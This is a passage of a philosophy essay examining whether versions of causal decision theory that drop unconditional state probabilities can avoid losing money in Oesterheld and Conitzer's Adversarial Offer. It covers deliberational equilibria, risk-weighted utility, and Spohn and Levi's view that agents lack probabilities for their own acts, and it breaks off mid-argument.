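# Causal decision theory without unconditional probabilities over states: can it escape the Adversarial Offer?

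## The Adversarial Offer and the theory it targets

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she is not certain what each option will lead to. In causal decision theory, one of its main branches, an option is evaluated by what choosing it would cause, regardless of what the choice would be evidence of. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, this theory is the prevailing view among theorists who distinguish it from its rival, evidential decision theory.

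The Adversarial Offer is a thought experiment that Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) use to challenge causal decision theory in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*. A seller predicts what a buyer will do and fills two boxes based on that prediction. A buyer who follows the standard causal rule pays for one of the boxes and loses money on average, though she could have kept her money by walking away. Oesterheld and Conitzer derive this result by assuming that she has a single unconditional probability distribution over the contents of the boxes. Not every causal theory includes such a distribution. Some causalists hold that a person cannot assign probabilities to her own acts while deliberating about them. Others model her beliefs with a set of distributions, or use only probabilities conditional on her acts. It is unclear whether any of these theories prevents the loss for a reason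 that would persuade someone who had never heard of the Adversarial Offer, and what each theory gives up elsewhere.

### Options, states and two kinds of probability

A decision problem contains options (or acts), which the agent chooses among, and states, which are the ways the world may be. She takes exactly one option and exactly one state obtains, and the two together determine her payoff. In the problems below, payoffs are in money and she is risk-neutral, so a dollar counts the same whether she is winning or losing. The expected value of an option is the average of its payoffs, each weighted by the probability of the state in which she would get it.

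The quarrel between the two branches is over which probability to use as the weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates it with a coin of unknown bias. Someone tosses the coin and it lands heads. That result makes heads on the next toss more likely, since it is evidence that the coin leans that way, but it does nothing to bring the next head about. Conditional probability measures the evidence. The probability of a state S conditional on an act A is

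P(S | A) = P(S and A) / P(A),

and when A is one of the agent's own options this is an act-conditional probability: how likely she finds the state on the supposition, treated as evidence, that she chooses A. Her unconditional state probability, P(S), is how likely she finds the state before taking any option as given. For an agent who has all of these numbers they hang together, because P(S) is the average of the act-conditional probabilities, weighted by her act probabilities (how likely she thinks it, while deliberating, that she will choose each option).

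Causal decision theory works only if the agent's choice does not affect which state obtains. Spencer and Wells show what goes wrong otherwise in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, where an extortionist in a car park tells a moviegoer that he will smash her windshield unless she pays him $10. She should pay, because a new windshield costs $1,000. But if the states are "broken" and "unbroken", refusing is better by $10 in both, which makes refusing seem right. The comparison fails because her payment determines which state obtains.

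The argument is far more plausible when restricted to states the agent can't influence. The resulting principle, causal dominance, is that an agent should prefer one option to another if the first is better in every such state.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem that divided decision theorists into two camps, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. Earlier, a reliable predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he predicted that she would take it alone, and left it empty if he predicted that she would take both.

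| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick's predictor hardly ever errs, but an accuracy of 0.75 is enough for evidential and causal decision theory to recommend different choices. Under evidential decision theory, one should choose the option with the highest evidential expectation, which is its expected value computed with act-conditional probabilities. For the opaque box alone this is 0.75 × $1,000,000 = $750,000. For both boxes it is 0.25 × $1,001,000 + 0.75 × $1,000 = $251,000. So the evidential theorist takes only the opaque box.

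The causal theorist objects that the million is already either in the opaque box or not. Let q be the agent's unconditional probability that it is there. The opaque box alone is then worth $1,000,000 × q, and both boxes are worth $1,000 more, whatever the value of q. The causal theorist doesn't even need a value for q, because taking both boxes is better in each column of the table and so wins by causal dominance. David Lewis, who helped develop the causal theory, complained that its noncausal rival recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news", since the one-boxer picks the act she would be most pleased to learn she had chosen, even though it improves nothing.

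Causal decision theory has several formulations. Some use the probabilities of conditionals of the form "if she were to do A, S would obtain", while Lewis used the probabilities of hypotheses about what depends causally on what. These formulations are equivalent in problems where the boxes are filled before the agent chooses. The agent should weight every option's payoffs by the same unconditional state probabilities and choose an option with the highest expected value. This rule is orthodox causal decision theory, and an option's expected value under it is the option's causal value.

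### The offer

Two boxes are for sale at $1 each, and the buyer may purchase one of them or neither, but not both. Yesterday the seller predicted her choice and put $3 in each box that he predicted she would not buy. Both of them believe that his prediction is accurate with probability 0.75. If he predicted box 1, only box 2 holds money; if he predicted box 2, only box 1 does; if he predicted that she would decline, both do. Net of the price, in dollars, the payoffs are these:

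| | Seller predicted box 1 | Seller predicted box 2 | Seller predicted decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Buy box 2 | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Declining is a sure option, one with the same payoff in every state. In every state, at least one box contains money, and the whole argument against the orthodox theory depends on this.

An accuracy of 0.75 doesn't determine how often the seller makes each of the two possible wrong predictions. We assume that each has probability 0.125, here and in later calculations unless we specify another model. A seller could achieve these probabilities by ordinary means if the buyer were a computer program and he owned a copy. He could run the copy to see what it chooses, then toss two coins. If at least one lands heads, he predicts that the buyer will choose what the copy chose. If both land tails, he tosses a third coin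 to decide which of the other two options to predict.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also assume that the seller can predict the outcome of any randomising device the buyer has. Without that assumption, the buyer could let a fair coin choose between the boxes. The seller would then predict which box she buys no more than half the time, and she would make at least $0.50 on average. But an orthodox buyer never strictly prefers tossing the coin to taking the box she values more, so the theory does not require the toss. And if the seller can see her reach for a coin and empties both boxes when she does, she will herself judge the toss a bad idea.

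The seller can also profit with less than 75% accuracy. If he predicts which box she will buy with probability ½ + ε, he can replace the $3 with any prize between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε). At an accuracy of 0.6, a prize of $2.25 leaves the buyer with an average loss of ten cents. People are often that predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds.

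### Why the orthodox buyer buys

On the evidential calculation the offer is a bad one. Conditional on her buying box 1, the probability that the seller predicted box 1 is 0.75, and each of the other predictions has probability 0.125. The evidential expectation of the purchase is

0.75 × (−1) + 0.125 × 2 + 0.125 × 2 = −0.25,

and box 2 comes out the same by symmetry. The even split of the errors plays no part in this, since either wrong prediction leaves the purchased box full. Declining is worth 0, so the evidential buyer declines. The seller, who expects to gain the quarter that she would lose, is sorry to see her go.

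An orthodox causal buyer does the sum with other weights. Write p₁, p₂ and p₀ for her unconditional probabilities that the seller predicted box 1, box 2 and declining. These sum to 1. Buying box 1 loses a dollar if he predicted box 1 and gains two dollars otherwise, so its causal value is −p₁ + 2(1 − p₁) = 2 − 3p₁. In the same way the causal value of buying box 2 is 2 − 3p₂. Adding them gives

(2 − 3p₁) + (2 − 3p₂) = 4 − 3(p₁ + p₂) = 4 − 3(1 − p₀) = 1 + 3p₀.

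Since p₀ cannot be negative, the two causal values sum to at least $1, so at least one of them is $0.50 or more. Declining has a causal value of $0. Orthodox causal decision theory therefore requires her to buy a box, whatever her distribution.

A few distributions show how little room she has.

| p₁ | p₂ | p₀ | Causal value of box 1 | Causal value of box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
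| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.70 | +1.85 |
| 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.75 | +1.625 | +1.625 |

The buyer will think a box is a bad buy only if she assigns a probability of more than ⅔ to the seller having predicted that she would choose it. She cannot think both boxes are bad buys, because the two probabilities cannot sum to more than 1. The bottom row shows the beliefs of a buyer who is certain that she will decline. She thinks the seller probably predicted this and filled both boxes, so the boxes look better to her than to the undecided buyer in the top row.

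The proof does not use the seller's accuracy, so telling the buyer more about how well he predicts her cannot make declining come out best. It does not use causal dominance either. Each purchase is worse than declining in one column of the payoff table and better in the other two, so no option dominates any other. Someone could accept causal dominance, take both boxes in Newcomb's problem because of it, and decline the seller's boxes without contradicting herself. The argument for buying comes from taking expected values with a single unconditional distribution over states.

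Not all causalists think their theory leads to a purchase. Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, points out that "orthodox" here means a theory that evaluates options by the beliefs the agent has before she deliberates. He prefers a causal theory on which the chosen option must have the highest expected value at the time of choice, when she has treated her own inclination as evidence about the prediction. This comes close to demanding a ratifiable option, one that is still causally best under the beliefs she would have on learning that she will choose it. No option in the offer is ratifiable. On learning that she will buy box 1, she values that box at −$0.25 and the other at +$1.625. On learning that she will decline, she values both at +$1.625.

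Schwarz concludes that she should remain undecided, which earns her a profit if the seller cannot foresee how her indecision will end. If the seller can foresee it, no choice and no state of indecision is stable. Even then, Schwarz sees no appeal in buying and finds declining intuitively better, though he could also understand someone who held that the norms of rationality don't settle what she should do.

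Schwarz is right that a causalist need not endorse the purchase. But the proof covers every distribution, including whichever one the buyer has when she finishes deliberating, and under each of them the causal value of some purchase is at least fifty cents higher than that of declining. So a causal theory that keeps such a distribution cannot justify declining on the ground that it has the highest causal value, and Schwarz's preference for declining needs another justification.

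### A loss that the buyer could have refused

Causal theorists have long been told that their theory costs them money. In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, two characters face Newcomb's problem. Erica takes one box and leaves with a million dollars, while Chloe takes both and leaves with ten thousand. One-boxers ask two-boxers like Chloe why they aren't rich if they are so clever. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, answers that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million available when they chose: "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Lewis thought the debate was a standoff, in which one-boxers could consistently remain unconvinced.

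Oesterheld and Conitzer designed their case to avoid this reply. They grant that a decision theory need not make its followers the richest in every problem. For any theory, there is a problem that pays people for following a different one, and the first theory's followers will end up poorer there through no fault in their reasoning. But such problems do not provide a general way to make people lose money when they could lose nothing. In Newcomb's problem, the two-boxer gains $1,000, and she would not pay more than that to play because she expects the opaque box to be empty. In the Adversarial Offer, she could have had a payoff of 0 whatever the seller predicted, so that payoff was not reserved for the irrational.

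They add that anyone who can predict orthodox causal buyers even moderately well has a motive to seek them out, because the seller in the Adversarial Offer makes an average of twenty-five cents on each sale. By contrast, a two-boxer can dismiss Newcomb's problem on the ground that she will almost certainly never meet anyone who leaves millions in boxes for people of the right character.

The causalist can reply that declining looks foolish too. An evidential agent who declines believes that each box has a 0.875 probability of holding $3, yet she turns down the chance to buy one for $1. If it is foolish to buy a box that one will at once expect to be empty, the causalist can say, it seems foolish too to turn down a box that one expects to be full. The evidential answer is that she expects the boxes to be full only as long as she does not try to buy one. To a causalist, that sounds like managing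 the news again. Lewis's standoff therefore survives in part. The full boxes are offered to people who will not buy them, which explains why the orthodox buyer fails to win. But this does not explain why she should pay to play when she knows that people like her lose on average.

The causalist may also object that a loss "in expectation" begs the question, since the figure of −$0.25 uses the act-conditional probabilities that she rejects as a guide to choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer concede that the two sides dispute the meaning of "expectation", so they add a Monday opt-out, in which an orthodox buyer takes a sure loss by paying a fee to avoid the boxes. But the figure is also roughly the average result for a large group of buyers. Of a thousand orthodox buyers who each purchase a box, about 750 will lose a dollar and about 250 will gain two, so the group loses about $250. And once the buyer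 has paid, she herself values her box at seventy-five cents, as the seller does.

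## Which assumption has to go, and how to judge a replacement

The proof that an orthodox buyer will buy a box assumes only that she has some unconditional distribution over the three states and that she chooses an option with the highest expected value under that distribution. It doesn't depend on how long she deliberated or how she arrived at her probabilities.

A causalist can't escape by placing further requirements on the buyer, because a conclusion that follows from two premises still follows when a third is added. We could require her beliefs to be well calibrated, or require her to reflect longer on what her own inclinations reveal about the prediction. In either case she would still have a probability distribution over the states, and a purchase would still maximise expected value under it.

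Adding a requirement to the two premises can make them impossible to satisfy together. Suppose the buyer must also know what she will choose and set her state probabilities accordingly. If she knew that she would buy box 1, she would value box 2 more and, as a maximiser, buy that instead, so she did not know it. The same problem arises if she supposedly knows that she will buy box 2 or decline. No buyer facing the offer can meet all three demands. That may be a reason to doubt that predictable maximisers can know their own choices in advance, but it is not an argument for declining. A causalist who wants the buyer to keep her money has to give up or weaken one of the original two premises.

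### Deliberating until the beliefs settle

The best-developed proposals for more reflection are the deliberational versions of causal decision theory. Brian Skyrms worked out the model, and Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce built theories of rational choice on it. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, describes the model as a loop. The agent computes the causal value of each option from her current beliefs, then raises her probability that she will take the option that looks best. She uses her act-conditional probabilities to revise her state probabilities to match, and computes the values again. She stops when another round would change nothing, which means her beliefs are at an equilibrium.

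Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, adds a condition from Skyrms on how an agent changes her act probabilities. The agent raises an option's probability if and only if its causal value is higher than that of the status quo, which is the average of the options' causal values weighted by her current act probabilities.

Suppose the buyer starts with a probability of 0.5 that she will buy box 1, 0.3 that she will buy box 2 and 0.2 that she will decline. Her state probabilities are then p₁ = 0.4375, p₂ = 0.3125 and p₀ = 0.25. Box 1 is worth about $0.69 to her, box 2 about $1.06, the status quo about $0.66 and declining nothing. She therefore becomes more confident that she will buy a box. If her deliberation settles, it settles at a probability of one half for each box and zero for declining, where each box has a causal value of $0.6875.

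The agent's deliberation can settle only at an equilibrium, where every option she still thinks she might take looks at least as good to her as any other. Declining always looks at least fifty cents worse than one of the boxes, so its probability must be zero at any equilibrium, however accurate the seller is. Solomon finds the same pattern in Spencer and Wells's Frustrater, where an agent may take an envelope with $40 in it or one of two boxes. A predictor has put $100 in box B if he expected her to take box A, $100 in box A if he expected her to take box B, and $50 in each if he expected her to take the envelope. As she deliberates, her probability of taking the envelope, the safe option, falls to zero.

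The deliberational theorists disagree about when an agent may stop deliberating and act. Joyce holds that she must first use all the free information that bears on her choice, including information about her own leanings, and that she has done so only at equilibrium. Arntzenius holds that an ideally rational person is always at equilibrium, and he treats the gradual process of deliberation only as an aid to seeing that an equilibrium exists. Armendt thinks both add something to causal decision theory that it doesn't need. He holds that the theory applies at every moment, using the beliefs the agent has then, and that it can be rational to act before reaching equilibrium because thinking takes time. This dispute makes no difference to the Adversarial Offer, because wherever the buyer stops, she has a probability distribution under which some box is worth buying.

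At equilibrium the two boxes tie, and Armendt's advice for ties is to "just pick". That is sensible when the payoffs don't depend on a prediction of her pick. Here the seller has filled the boxes according to which one he expects her to pick, so she still loses 25 cents on average. She can work out this expected loss at equilibrium, even though each purchase has a causal value of almost 70 cents there.

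### Staying undecided

Schwarz's theory departs from the second premise, though it looks like a stricter member of the same family. In *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz holds that only a ratifiable option is permissible, and the offer has none. If he merely added this condition to the orthodox rule, he would have another set of demands that no buyer could satisfy. Instead he gives up the idea that an option is rational to choose whenever it has the highest value under the agent's current beliefs. When no option is ratifiable, he thinks, she should be in a stable state of indecision, in which no option looks better to her than remaining undecided. So Schwarz's buyer still has a distribution under which some box looks better than declining, but she isn't entitled to act on that ranking.

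But she eventually leaves with or without a box, and the value of her indecision depends on how it ends. Schwarz distinguishes two views of indecision. It could be a distinctive psychological state in which a chancy process below the level of the person selects the act, or it could just be the agent's uncertainty about what she will do, a view he tentatively attributes to Arntzenius.

Schwarz's claim that the undecided buyer makes a profit fits best with treating indecision as a chancy process. If the process is equally likely to select either box and the seller can't foresee the result, it earns her at least $0.50 on average, just as an unpredictable coin would. If the seller always predicts that she will buy one of the two, each box bought outright is also worth $0.50 to her, so she has no reason to give up her indecision. But if indecision is only uncertainty, the seller may well foresee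 how it ends, since a copy of her program can already have made the choice while she is still unsure. And the offer as Oesterheld and Conitzer state it gives the seller an accuracy of 0.75 about what she finally does, however she comes to do it, so the undecided buyer's profit depends on a different offer with a less accurate seller.

Given that accuracy, indecision is unstable too. In a related problem with three boxes, Schwarz computes the value of a foreseeable state of indecision by averaging what the agent would get from each act if the predictor had foreseen it. The corresponding calculation for a buyer torn evenly between the two boxes uses the evidential expectation of each purchase, because the seller here sometimes errs:

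0.5 × (−$0.25) + 0.5 × (−$0.25) = −$0.25.

Given the same beliefs, declining is worth $0 and buying a particular box outright has a causal value of $0.6875. She would rather take any option than stay undecided, but whichever one she chooses, she will wish she had chosen another.

For problems without an equilibrium, the post *Dicing with death* on Schwarz's blog considers either accepting that decision theory gives no verdict or adding a rule for selecting among states that are not equilibria. Such a rule could select declining, which would match Schwarz's intuition, but the verdict would then depend entirely on the added rule. A rule that ranked the options by causal value would select buying a box, while one that ranked them by evidential expectation would select declining, for the reason that evidential theorists have given from the start.

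### Choosing a whole policy

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a different revision, in which the agent evaluates plans for a whole series of decisions instead of evaluating each decision when she comes to it. They consider it for the version of their case with an opt-out, where the seller makes his prediction on Sunday and on Monday offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. An orthodox buyer pays, because she foresees that she will buy a box on Tuesday and expects to lose $0.25 by doing so. Under the revision, the buyer carries out on Tuesday whatever policy she would have committed herself to on Monday. She compares four policies: pay the fee, buy box 1, buy box 2, or refuse everything. Refusing everything is better than paying the fee in every state, so she does not pay.

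That removes the sure loss but not the expected loss. The contents of the boxes are already fixed on Monday, and the original proof shows that under any distribution, one of the two buying policies has a higher causal value than refusing everything. The basic offer has no fee to avoid and only one decision, so the policies are just the three options, and the buyer still buys a box.

She would get a different answer if she evaluated her policies from a time before the prediction, when committing to one could still influence what the seller put in the boxes. But it is hard to justify going back that far. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine an agent who decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint. A predictor scans her brain on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If she must follow the policy she would have wanted to commit to before her first decision, she takes one box, because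 the peppermint decision came before the scan. Without that decision, her first decision would come after the scan, and she would take both boxes. A causal theorist can hardly accept that such a trivial choice should determine how many boxes she takes.

### Keeping the distribution and adding caution

Solomon keeps the single distribution and openly replaces the rule for using it. He takes the replacement from Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, in which an agent may care about risk itself, over and above the fact that an extra dollar matters less to her the more she has. Her attitude to risk is a function r, which takes the probability of doing at least so well and returns the weight she gives it. To value an option, she orders its possible payoffs from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ. She starts from the worst and adds each improvement with its weight:

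value = x₁ + (x₂ − x₁) × r(probability of at least x₂) + … + (xₙ − xₙ₋₁) × r(probability of xₙ).

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected value. Solomon's worked examples use r(p) = p², which shrinks every probability short of certainty.

Buying a box in the Adversarial Offer loses $1 if the box is empty, and a full box improves on that outcome by $3. A buyer who thinks the box is full with probability f weights the improvement by f², so she values the purchase at −1 + 3f². The state probabilities are still unconditional, as in the orthodox theory.

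| Probability that the box is full | Orthodox causal value | Value with squared probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +$0.50 | −$0.25 |
| 0.667 | +$1.00 | +$0.33 |
| 0.875 | +$1.625 | +$1.30 |
| 0.9 | +$1.70 | +$1.43 |

A buyer who thinks each box is 50% likely to be full therefore declines, without abandoning her distribution. But she buys a box if she thinks it is 90% likely to be full, and the threshold is a probability of about 0.577. She declines only if both boxes fall below that threshold. Their probabilities of being full sum to 1 + p₀, so this can happen only if p₀, her probability that the seller expected her to buy neither box, is less than about 0.155.

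This condition is awkward because a decision to decline is evidence that the seller expected her to decline. Once she is certain that she will decline, she thinks each box is full with probability 0.875, values it at $1.30 and wants to buy. If she is certain that she will buy but equally likely to choose either box, she values each at about −$0.05 and wants to decline. Her deliberation can settle only between these two certainties, where all three options are worth $0 to her. With a seller of the usual accuracy, her probability of buying a box is then about 0.95 and her probability of declining is about 0.05.

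Solomon's results for the Frustrater are much more favourable. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, the equilibrium probability of taking the envelope is about 0.85. He leaves open whether such probabilities are only the agent's expectations about herself or also determine how often she takes each option. If they do determine this, the seller in the Adversarial Offer can expect a good profit from the squaring buyer.

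The seller can guarantee that she buys by raising the prize to $3.20. If errors are distributed as before, p₀ is at least 0.125, so one of the boxes has a probability of at least 0.5625 of being full. That box is worth at least −1 + 3.2 × 0.5625² = $0.0125 to her, so she buys regardless of what she expects to do, and loses 20 cents on average.

More caution would protect her. If r is a whole-number power of p, it has to be at least the ninth power before a buyer who is certain that she will decline the original $3 boxes is content to have declined. Solomon accepts that his theory has this limit, and notes that an agent who is sure enough that the Frustrater expected her to take the envelope will prefer a box under every risk function except the most extreme, which depends only on the worst outcome. He doesn't regard this as a defect. He argues that anyone who insists on the envelope, whatever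 the agent's beliefs and attitude to risk, must appeal to how badly box-takers do on average, and so rely on the act-conditional probabilities that causalists reject. The reply is fair to causalists, but it doesn't stop the seller from profiting.

The strength of Solomon's proposal is its motivation. The economist Maurice Allais published his paradox in 1953, well before anyone had formulated causal decision theory. Solomon's version of the paradox uses a hundred numbered tickets, with prizes in units of utility.

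| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, lottery A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| First choice, lottery B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second choice, lottery C | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Second choice, lottery D | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In these choices, which involve no predictor, many people prefer B to A because B is a sure thing. They also prefer C to D because they will probably get nothing either way and may as well try for the larger prize. Expected utility theory doesn't allow both preferences. The last column is the same within each choice, so anyone who prefers B to A should prefer D to C. With squared probabilities, A is worth 0.9901 against 1 for B, and C is worth 0.02 against 0.0121 for D, which matches both preferences.

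Solomon does not claim that these preferences are rational. If they are, he says, causalists already have a theory on which the safe option is sometimes rational. If they are not, causalists can dismiss the attraction of the envelope as another case of the same irrationality. That dismissal is harder to defend in the Adversarial Offer, where the buyer who ignores the attraction of safety loses money.

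### What a replacement has to do

These revisions fail or succeed in different respects, so it helps to separate three tests.

The first question is whether the theory requires, permits or forbids buying a box. Orthodox causal decision theory requires it. A theory that forbids it protects everyone who follows the theory. A theory that permits both buying and declining gives weaker protection, because someone can follow it and still buy a box, and the seller then profits from her. When the verdict depends on the buyer's beliefs, the relevant beliefs are those she would have after deciding to decline, because a theory that then tells her to buy does not protect her. Solomon's theory with squared probabilities fails this test. A theory that gives no verdict, as Schwarz contemplates, does not forbid buying either.

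The second test is whether the theory keeps causal dominance. Oesterheld and Conitzer treat it as the core of causal decision theory and discuss giving it up as a separate response from modifying the theory. Since no option in their offer dominates another, a theory can pass this test and still forbid the purchase. Solomon's theory still recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If q is the probability that the million is there, the opaque box alone is worth $1,000,000 × r(q) and both boxes are worth $1,000 more, whatever r is. Choosing a policy from the standpoint of a time before the prediction fails this test, because the chosen policy is to take one box.

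A theory could pass both of these tests and still be worthless because it is ad hoc. The third test is therefore whether the restriction is general and has reasons behind it other than blocking the Adversarial Offer. The rule "maximise causal value, unless someone who has predicted your choice is selling you boxes, in which case keep your money" fails this test. It forbids the purchase and keeps dominance in Newcomb's problem, where nobody is selling anything, but only someone trying to save causal decision theory from Oesterheld and Conitzer's argument would believe it. Someone may discover a good rule by thinking about the Adversarial Offer, but the reasons for it would have to persuade a person who had never heard of the offer.

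A buyer who adopts a general cautious rule because of the seller must also follow it when there is no seller, which can mean turning down good bets. For example, the buyer who raises probabilities to the ninth power must refuse to pay a dollar for an ordinary raffle ticket with a 0.875 chance of winning three dollars.

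## Denying probabilities to one's own acts

A causalist who wants to reject the premise that the buyer has a probability distribution over the seller's predictions can appeal to Wolfgang Spohn's 1977 argument that a decision maker has no probabilities for the acts she is choosing among. Isaac Levi came to agree, and summed up the idea as "deliberation crowds out prediction". Both were writing about choice in general, decades before anyone described the Adversarial Offer, so their reasons can't be ad hoc in the way that a rule against buying from such sellers would be.

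### From acts to boxes

Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* distinguishes a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that an agent who is making a choice does not assign a probability of one or zero to any of her options. The strong thesis is that she assigns them no probabilities at all. Only the strong thesis could help the buyer, because an agent who is unsure what she will do can still assign probabilities to her options.

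The strong thesis covers only the options she is choosing among now. Other people may predict what she will do, and Levi allows her to predict her own later choices. She may also keep her act-conditional probabilities, such as a probability of 0.75 that the seller predicted box 1 if she buys box 1. But the thesis extends to other events that are correlated with her choice. As Rabinowicz points out, if an event E is more likely given an act A than without it, or less likely, then

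P(A) = [P(E) − P(E | not A)] / [P(E | A) − P(E | not A)].

Anyone who has the three probabilities on the right therefore has a probability for A as well.

Applying this formula to the Adversarial Offer is our own step. Let q₁ be the buyer's probability that she will buy box 1. The seller predicted box 1 with probability 0.75 if she buys it and 0.125 if she does not, so

p₁ = 0.75q₁ + 0.125(1 − q₁) = 0.125 + 0.625q₁.

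The other two options work the same way. Solving for the act probability gives q₁ = (p₁ − 0.125)/0.625, so a buyer who thinks there is a 43.75% chance that the seller predicted box 1 is committed to a 50% chance that she will buy it. If she has no probability for buying box 1, she cannot have a precise probability that he predicted it. The proof that she must buy a box then lacks the distribution it requires.

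If the buyer had certain information about the seller, she would have to assign probabilities to her own acts. Suppose she learns that, among people who made any given choice, he predicted 75% correctly. She also learns that, among people for whom he made any given prediction, 75% did as he predicted. In both cases the errors are split evenly between the other two options. Only one distribution fits both statistics, and it gives each option and each prediction a probability of one third. A defender of the thesis must say that the buyer cannot adopt both statistics as her own probabilities while she deliberates.

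The argument from acts to boxes also assumes that the buyer uses the seller's accuracy. She would not do so under the causal theory that Spohn defended for decades. Spohn (2012) explains in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* that this theory treats a prediction that the act does not cause as probabilistically independent of the act, and the predictor's record plays no part in the calculation. The denominator in Rabinowicz's formula is then zero, and no act probability follows. But a buyer who reasons this way has a single distribution over the predictions, so the proof applies to her and she buys a box. The thesis can help her only if she keeps her act-conditional probabilities and gives up her unconditional ones.

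### Betting on oneself

The main argument for the thesis starts from the idea that a probability is a betting rate. If someone is equally willing to buy or sell, for $90, a ticket that pays $200 if it rains, her betting rate for rain, and therefore her probability, is 90/200, or 0.45.

This breaks down for bets on what she is about to do. Suppose a bystander offers the buyer an $8 ticket that pays $12 if she buys box 1. If she buys both the ticket and box 1, she is sure to make at least $3, more than she could make without the ticket. If the ticket costs 20 cents and pays 30, it adds only ten cents to the value of box 1, and she may well ignore it. The price is two thirds of the prize in both cases. Her willingness to bet depends on the size of the gain instead of the ratio, so she has no betting rate for buying box 1. This is Spohn's argument as Rabinowicz reconstructs it.

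Rabinowicz objects that she should take the large ticket only if she is confident that she will then buy the box. If the argument requires her to be certain that she will choose rationally, it conflicts with the weak thesis. He suggests a repair on Spohn's behalf that assumes only that she thinks it likely that she would buy the box. The offer of the ticket then already raises her probability of buying it, so the bet changes the probability it was meant to measure.

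But the repaired argument seems to prove too much, because a bet on what she does next month could change her motives in the same way. One can exclude that case by imagining that she forgets the bet as soon as she makes it, but she has no time to forget a bet on a choice she is making now.

Rabinowicz accepts that an agent has no betting rates for her current options, but denies that she therefore lacks probabilities for them. He thinks the connection between probabilities and bets is looser than Spohn and Levi assume. He describes an arrangement that could reveal her probability without influencing her. She agrees to trade a ticket at a given price without knowing whether she will have to buy or sell it. Suppose the ticket pays $1 if she buys box 1, and her probability of buying the box is 0.5. At a price of 40 cents, she expects to gain 10 cents if she has to buy the ticket and lose 10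 cents if she has to sell it. If she judges such arrangements by their worst expected value, she will accept only a price of 50 cents, which matches her probability. Rabinowicz admits that an agent will rarely be so completely ignorant of which side she must take, but her probability can exist even if it is hard to measure.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, uses bets to make a different argument. Suppose an agent prefers a to b, and someone offers her a bet that pays S if she chooses a. She now has four options, because she can combine either act with accepting or refusing the bet. She should be willing to pay any price up to S for the bet, since she can choose a and collect S. Her betting rate for a is therefore one. If this is also her probability for a, she is certain that she will not choose b. Levi holds that an act is not available to an agent who is certain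 she will not perform it. Only a is then available, so the principle that she should choose a over b rules out no available option. Levi thinks that principles of rational choice must sometimes do so, and he therefore denies that she has probabilities for her own acts.

Rabinowicz replies by comparing the agent to a motorist behind a slow vehicle, who is willing to change lanes and accelerate but does not want to accelerate if he doubts that he would change lanes. Likewise, an agent may be willing to choose a and bet on it without being willing to make the bet considered on its own. Levi answers that a deliberating agent chooses the act and the bet together, so she cannot doubt that the act will accompany the bet. If she considered the bet on its own, she would be treating the act as outside her control and would no longer be deliberating about it.

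Levi also does not think act probabilities are incoherent in themselves. An agent could have them, but they would be a "useless epiphenomenon" as long as they did not determine her betting rates or expected values. If the box buyer uses her act-conditional probabilities to calculate p₁, however, her act probabilities would not be useless in this sense, because they would help determine the expected value of each box.

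The betting arguments face a further difficulty when the bet is on the seller's prediction. Imagine a ticket that pays $1 if he predicted box 1. A causalist can't now affect whether it wins, so owning it adds the same amount to the causal value of all three options. The ticket therefore gives her no new reason to buy box 1, and she can have an ordinary betting rate for the prediction. If betting rates are probabilities, the formula converts this one into a probability for her own act. An evidentialist's betting rate would be harder to measure, because buying box 1 would be evidence that her ticket wins, which would give her a new reason to buy it. So a causalist who wants to deny that she has state probabilities needs a reason other than the betting arguments.

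### Are act probabilities useless?

Spohn's other, simpler argument is that a decision maker chooses the act she likes best, however probable it is, so the theory has no reason to give her acts probabilities. *The Core of Free Will* (Spohn 2007) connects this to the difference between asking "What shall I do?" and asking what someone will do. To answer the first question, a person considers her aims and what her acts would bring about. She doesn't need to consider how likely she is to perform each act, although an observer may reasonably want to know.

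Rabinowicz replies that a person may already have good evidence about what she will do, and starting to deliberate gives her no reason to discard it. He asks why her mind would need to keep a forecast of her choice separate from the process of choosing if the forecast does no harm. The forecast might even help her see which options are not worth much thought. It could also explain why some deliberations fail to settle. Spohn answered in correspondence that decision theory is not a theory of the process of deliberation.

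Joyce (2002) argues in *Levi on causal decision theory* that beliefs about one's own acts help explain action but do not justify it. An agent can see herself as free to do A only if she believes that deciding to do A will cause her to do it, and she can't reach a deliberate decision without forming beliefs about what she is deciding. Because those beliefs are self-fulfilling, she can adopt them without the evidence she would need for other beliefs. Joyce agrees with his opponents that "I am likely to do A, so I should do A" is bad reasoning. He guards against it by keeping an act's probability out of the calculation of that act's expected utility.

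That safeguard fails for a causal buyer who lets her inclinations inform her beliefs about the boxes. The causal value of box 1 is 2 − 3p₁, and substituting for p₁ gives

2 − 3(0.125 + 0.625q₁) = 1.625 − 1.875q₁.

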